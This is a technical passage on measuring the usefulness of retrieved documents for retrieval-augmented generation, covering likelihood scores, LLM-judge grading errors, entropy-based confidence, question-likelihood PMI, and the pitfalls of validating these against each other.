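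If the generator samples its answers, even a perfect score will disagree with the sampled results on some pairs of documents. Suppose the generator answers correctly 70% of the time with one document and 30% with another. When exactly one of two sampled answers is right, it comes from the better document only 84% of the time. Sampling several answers per document reduces this noise.

Step 6 is necessary because the generator usually reads several documents together. Ranking documents by likelihood requires gold answers, which the held-out questions have, so this step tests the score as a training target. If a retriever has already learned from the score, its own ranking should be tested the same way. In SpecUBench, Zhang and colleagues found that a large improvement in ranking raised accuracy by only about half a point, and a small sample would miss a gain of that size. If two sets of documents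 lead to different grades on 10% of questions, a half-point gain reaches twice its standard error at about 16,000 questions.

The second generator should come from a different model family. A gain that appears only with the first generator may still be useful, but it will probably be lost if the model is changed.

### Why pooling questions misleads

The comparison has to stay within a question because questions differ in difficulty. In this invented example, each of two questions has three documents.

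| Question | Gold-answer likelihood | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.48 | Wrong |
| Easy | 0.45 | Right |
| Easy | 0.44 | Right |
| Hard | 0.08 | Wrong |
| Hard | 0.07 | Wrong |
| Hard | 0.06 | Right |

Within each question, the score ranks every document that leads to a wrong answer above every document that leads to a right one, so it gets all four pairs wrong. A system that used the top document for each question would answer both questions wrongly, although each has a document that leads to the right answer. Pooling all six documents still makes the score look useful, because the mean likelihood is 0.32 for right answers and 0.21 for wrong ones, and likelihood has a correlation of 0.28 with correctness.

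The pooled result comes from the easy question, which has both higher likelihoods and more right answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with ten responses to each of two questions. For the first question, nine responses are right and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is right and all ten score 0. If we draw one right and one wrong response from the pool of 20, the right one has the higher score 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either question, the figure is 50% because all ten scores are the same.

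Researchers in machine translation face the same choice when they test automatic quality measures. *Ties Matter* (2023) reports that the field's annual evaluation, WMT, traditionally computed correlations within each source text. WMT pooled all translations in 2021, and in 2022 it reported both versions, plus a third that grouped translations by system. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a useful control, a measure that reads only the source text and so gives every translation of that text the same score. This measure cannot distinguish better translations of a text from worse ones, so a good test should rank it low.

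Gold-answer likelihood without a document can serve as the same kind of control in retrieval. It has one value per question, so it cannot rank documents. If it predicts correctness in a pooled test almost as well as the full score does, the test mostly measures how easy the questions are.

### Errors in the grades

The check also depends on how the generated answers are graded. Text matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, and a program that only searches the reply for the gold answer will accept "It was not 1791" when the gold answer is 1791.

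Even random grading errors distort the pair comparison. Suppose 30% of document pairs truly have one right and one wrong answer, the score orders 80% of those correctly, and the grader gets 5% of answers wrong. About a fifth of the pairs that appear to differ will do so only because of a grading error. The score orders those pairs no better than chance, so its measured accuracy falls from 80% to 74%.

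A language model used as a judge can recognize a correct answer in different wording, but it may fail to follow the gold answer, or reference, in its prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested this by replacing references with wrong answers. Each replacement was either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-5. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The judge should accept whichever candidate matches the reference in its prompt.

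The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions. The original figures differ slightly between the two tests because the tests use different candidates.

| Judge | Random test: original reference | Random test: replaced | Plausible test: original reference | Plausible test: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 92.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 91.7 | 72.6 |
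| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 99.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.1 |

The largest losses came from judges rejecting answers that matched the replacement reference. The judges' own knowledge appears to be the cause, since the drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own answer. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Larger models were not consistently better. More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop in the random SciQ test from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

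These references were deliberately wrong, so the drops don't measure how often judges fail on ordinary questions. With the original references, the judges in the table were right about 92% of the time or more, and GPT-5 kept nearly all of its accuracy after the swap. Judges are most likely to fail when a gold answer conflicts with something they have learned well, for instance because a company's documents define a common term in an unusual way.

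A dataset may also contain a wrong gold answer. Gold-answer likelihood is then higher for documents that support the mistake, while a judge that overrides the reference may mark the true answer as correct. The pair comparison would count this dataset error as an error in the score. Manually checking the answers on which a judge and a text-matching program disagree would find many such cases.

### When the score and the grade share the same evidence

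Grading errors can also make a poor score look good, if the score and the grade have the same flaw. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) studied this problem outside retrieval, in scores that decide which model should handle a request. Researchers often validate such a score against an easily computed label, such as whether a keyword appears. If the score and the label use the same text, they may agree because of that text's surface wording.

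In one example, a score measured how differently two models began their replies to a possibly harmful request, using only the first 50 characters. A keyword rule applied to the same characters labelled whether one model refused and the other didn't. The score separated the two labels almost perfectly, with an *AUC* of 0.985. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. When a judge labelled the complete replies instead, the AUC was only 0.592. The keyword rule had found 13 disagreements, but the judge found that both models had made the same decision in 11 of them.

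A test on HotpotQA gave clearer evidence because Weon and Kang changed only how much text the score and label used, keeping the scoring method, labelling rule and judge fixed. At 50 characters, the score had an AUC of 0.697 against the label and 0.513 against actual correctness, a gap of 0.184. From 120 characters onward, the gap never exceeded 0.045. The 50-character score could not predict correctness, but it still predicted whether the answer string would appear later in the reply, with an AUC of 0.634.

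Weon and Kang also removed the models' stock opening phrases in a second refusal test. The score's AUC against the keyword label fell from 0.866 to 0.596, while deleting the same number of characters at random lowered it by only 0.042. The AUC against real refusal decisions stayed near 0.52. Most of the score's agreement with the keyword label therefore came from the stock openings.

Gold-answer likelihood and text matching also overlap, because both depend on the gold answer's exact wording. If the gold answer is "USA", a document that leads the generator to write "the United States" gets a low likelihood and fails the text match. The score and the grade then agree, even though the answer is correct. Or's study of prior knowledge in RAG is an extreme case because it computed the score and the accuracy from the same probabilities.

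A report on the check should therefore state which text the score and the grader each use, and give the agreement with both human-checked correctness and any grade used in its place. Weon and Kang also ask researchers to release the generated answers so that others can grade them again. In a random sample of 38 papers on choosing between models, they found that none released these answers and only three had checked their label against what it was meant to measure.

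The audit doesn't show how common the problem is, because 13 of its 20 controlled tests ended without a verdict and all 20 used the same pair of small models. A score can also pass the audit and still make poor top choices. One score for mathematical solutions triggered no warning and had a within-problem AUC of 0.854, yet its top choice was wrong on 19.2% of the problems that had a correct solution available. The same can happen with a score that does well in step 5, which is another reason to run the end-to-end test.

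### What the replacements need, cost and miss

The table compares gold-answer likelihood with its main replacements for one question with 20 candidate documents. The counts exclude the answer given without a document, since ranking doesn't require it.

| Method | Needs a gold answer? | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-answer likelihood | Yes | 20 forward passes | Ignores rival answers and other wordings |
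| Grading one answer per document, as in eRAG | Yes | 20 generated answers | Gives no credit for partial help |
| SePer | Yes | 200 sampled answers | Depends on an entailment model |
| Verbal judgement | No | A pseudo-answer and a written ranking | Misses what a particular model needs |
| Confidence in the generated answer | No | 20 generated answers, up to 20 forward passes | Rewards confident errors |
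| Likelihood of the question | No | 20 forward passes | May reward documents that are merely on topic |
| Trained predictor of usefulness | For training only | One prediction for the whole set | Predicts usefulness weakly |

Grading generated answers matches the definition of usefulness most closely. It works with closed models that return no token probabilities, and it lets the generator reason or choose its own wording. The grades are coarse, though, so many documents tie. Likelihood can break these ties. It can also reduce the amount of grading by selecting the best five of the 20 documents first, but this may drop a useful document that likelihood ranks too low.

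### Confidence in the generated answer

Without gold answers, one option is to measure how confident the model is in whatever it writes. Hua and colleagues do this with a measure called *Grounding Generation Utility* (GroGU). It is the change in confidence when the model reads the documents *D*:

$$\text{GroGU}(q, D) = \gamma(y_D \mid q, D) - \gamma(y_0 \mid q).$$

Here *y<sub>D</sub>* is the answer the model writes with the documents, *y<sub>0</sub>* is the answer it writes without them, and *γ* is the model's confidence. The best version of *γ* is the negative of the average token entropy,

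$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where the sum covers every token *v* that the model could write next. Entropy is low when one token dominates. As with gold-answer likelihood, the baseline doesn't change the order of the documents, so the best document by GroGU is the one that gives the lowest entropy.

Many tokens in an answer are easy to predict whether or not the answer is right. In one example, a model had to say who hosted the quiz show *They Think It's All Over*. After reading the right passage, it correctly named Nick Hancock and Lee Mack, with an average entropy of 0.569. After reading a passage that lacked the answer, it wrongly named Jonathan Ross, but the average entropy fell to 0.466 because the reply repeated much of the question. Hua and colleagues therefore average entropy over *key tokens* only. They run the model on the same answer without the documents and keep the tokens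 whose entropy changes by more than 0.05. If there are none, they use the 10% with the highest entropy. This rule raises the wrong answer's average to 1.024 and leaves the right answer's at 0.569.

The first test of GroGU was whether it scored a document containing the answer higher than a distractor, the retriever's highest-ranked document that lacks the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which it did.

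| Model | Natural Questions: distractor | Natural Questions: random document | SQuAD: distractor | SQuAD: random document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 90.7 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 91.0 |

This test measures whether a document contains the answer, not whether the model answers correctly. When Hua and colleagues used GroGU to pick between two prompts, only one of which led to a correct answer, it picked the right one about two thirds of the time for these models. It was no more accurate for two models with 32 billion parameters, at 64.4% for Qwen2.5 and 59.3% for Olmo 3.1.

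GroGU was more successful as a training signal. Hua and colleagues used it to train a model that rewrites questions from a conversation so that they work as search queries without the earlier turns. For each question, they took up to 25 rewrites by GPT-4, retrieved ten documents with each, and measured the generator's confidence given those documents. They first trained the rewriter to imitate the rewrites that led to the highest confidence, and then to favor them over those that led to the lowest.

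Compared with the untrained rewriter, accuracy rose by up to 9.4 points and the mean reciprocal rank of the labelled passage by up to 18.2. Some of this gain came from learning to imitate GPT-4, regardless of how the training rewrites were chosen. With a dense retriever on the TopiOCQA dataset, Qwen's accuracy was 54.3% before training, 60.2% after training on randomly chosen rewrites, and 60.7% after training on those chosen by GroGU. With BM25, choosing rewrites by GroGU helped more, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 56.2%.

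### Why confidence can reward a wrong answer

Entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which answers they belong to. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers. With document A, the wrong answer has probability 0.95 and the right one 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.20. With document B, the right answer has probability 0.70 and the wrong one 0.30, which gives an entropy of 0.61. Selecting the document with the lower entropy picks A, and the model then gives the wrong answer. Gold-answer likelihood picks B because it depends on the probability of the right answer.

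In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. For each of 5,008 questions from five datasets, Llama 3.1-8B read ten retrieved passages separately, and the system kept the answer with the lowest entropy. This raised the average word overlap with the gold answer (F1) to 51.5, from 47.7 with the retriever's top passage. A passage counted as misleading if two language models both judged it so. By that measure, 30.3% of the chosen passages were misleading, compared with 28.9% for passages picked at random. Choosing by low entropy probably helps by excluding passages from which the model can draw no clear answer, but it doesn't separate passages that support the right answer from those that support a wrong one.

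In one example, a misleading passage had the lowest entropy of the ten, 0.0013, compared with 0.0021 for a passage that supported the right answer. Averaging over only the key tokens cannot fix this kind of error, because the wrong name or date itself has low entropy. Better retrieval may make the problem more common. Misleading passages made up 20.3% of the top ten from Contriever, 28.9% from the stronger BGE-M3, and 35.0% after a large reranker reordered BGE-M3's results.

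Hsu and colleagues reduced the problem by placing fixed text between the passage and the question. They used reinforcement learning to find wording that raises the model's entropy more on misleading passages than on supporting ones. The share of misleading choices fell to 26.0% and F1 rose to 53.4, but exact-match accuracy improved by only about one point, to 41.4%. The method needs gold answers to produce its training labels, but not after training.

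Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree has the same weakness. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, describes a question about which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion honours. The right answer is Seti I, but the system retrieved facts about Ramesses II, who built the temple next door, and gave his name in all five samples. In Julka's tests, all five samples agreed for 59% of the wrong answers from a system with a dense retriever, and for 42% of those from a system that retrieved from a network of linked facts. Such errors can also come from something false that the model learned in training, rather than from retrieval.

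Julka accepted an answer only if the samples agreed and both the passages and the linked facts supported it. This raised accuracy from 69.7% to 91.9%, but only 7.7% of answers passed all three checks.

### The likelihood of the question

A model can also score documents by how predictable they make the question. Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a way to choose the order of retrieved documents. For a question *q* and a context *c*, which is the documents in a given order, they compute

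$$\text{PMI}(q, c) = \log \frac{p(q \mid c)}{p(q)}.$$

Scoring the candidate orders requires neither a gold answer nor a generated one. In the reported tests, it added 0.8 seconds per question, while generating an answer took about 10 seconds.

Liu and colleagues derive a link between this quantity and the odds of a right answer from two assumptions. The first is that, given the context, knowing that the model answers correctly doesn't change the probability of the question. The second is that the context doesn't affect the question's probability when the model answers wrongly. Distractors make the second assumption doubtful, since a passage can closely match the question and still cause a wrong answer.

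The two assumptions also conflict if they hold exactly. Let *w* be the probability of the right answer given the context. Averaging over right and wrong answers gives

$$p(q \mid c) = w\,p(q \mid c) + (1 - w)\,p(q),$$

so that *p(q | c) = p(q)* unless *w* is 1. The PMI would then always be zero whenever a wrong answer was possible. The case for the measure therefore rests on the experiments.

Those experiments show a small benefit. For each question in Natural Questions, Liu and colleagues moved the document containing the answer through a list of 20 and compared accuracy for the orders with the highest and lowest PMI. The base version of Llama 3-8B scored 52.1% with the highest-PMI order and 46.9% with the lowest. The instruction-tuned version scored 69.0% and 67.7%, but with 30 documents it did slightly better with the lowest-PMI order.

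They then used PMI to reorder documents without knowing which one contained the answer. One method rotates the list and keeps the rotation with the highest PMI. PMI tends to be highest when the answer document is at either end of the prompt, so the other method finds documents that give a high PMI in both positions and moves them to the front. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 questions from Natural Questions.

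| Model | Random order | Highest PMI | Likely answer document first | Known answer document first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 62.9 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, base | 47.7 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 61.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 66.4 |

On ELI5, whose questions need long explanations, the gains were below one point. All these tests reorder a fixed set of documents, so they don't show whether PMI can choose which documents to include. PMI may be less reliable for choosing documents, because a passage about a later production of *The Magic Flute* could make a question about the opera's premiere more predictable without helping to answer it.

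### Predicting usefulness before or after the answer

Tian and colleagues combined several weak signals to predict whether a set of retrieved documents would help. They trained a linear model on 8,757 Natural Questions queries to weight the retriever's scores, the perplexity of the documents given the question, and measures of readability and document quality. A second version also used the perplexity of the generated answer. Training requires gold answers, but predicting for a new question does not.

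The table gives rank correlations across the test questions, with BM25's top two documents in the prompt. Answer quality is word overlap with the gold answer, and usefulness is again the gain in that overlap.

| Signals | Usefulness | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval signals | 0.215 | 0.245 |
| Retrieval signals and document perplexity | 0.237 | 0.282 |
| All signals available before the answer | 0.238 | 0.295 |
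| Answer perplexity alone | 0.147 | 0.304 |
| All signals, including answer perplexity | 0.254 | 0.373 |

Answer perplexity predicts the quality of an answer about twice as well as it predicts whether the documents helped. A model may be confident because it could have answered correctly without the documents. Even the full combination correlates with usefulness at only about 0.25. Results were similar with two stronger retrieval systems.

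As the number of documents rose from two to ten, predictions made before the answer was generated became less accurate, while those based on answer perplexity became more accurate. With ten documents, perplexity alone did almost as well as all the signals combined. Tian and colleagues tested only one dataset and one 8-billion-parameter model, and they compared different questions rather than different documents for the same question. Their predictor could help a system decide whether to use retrieval for a question, but the results don't show whether it can choose between two documents.
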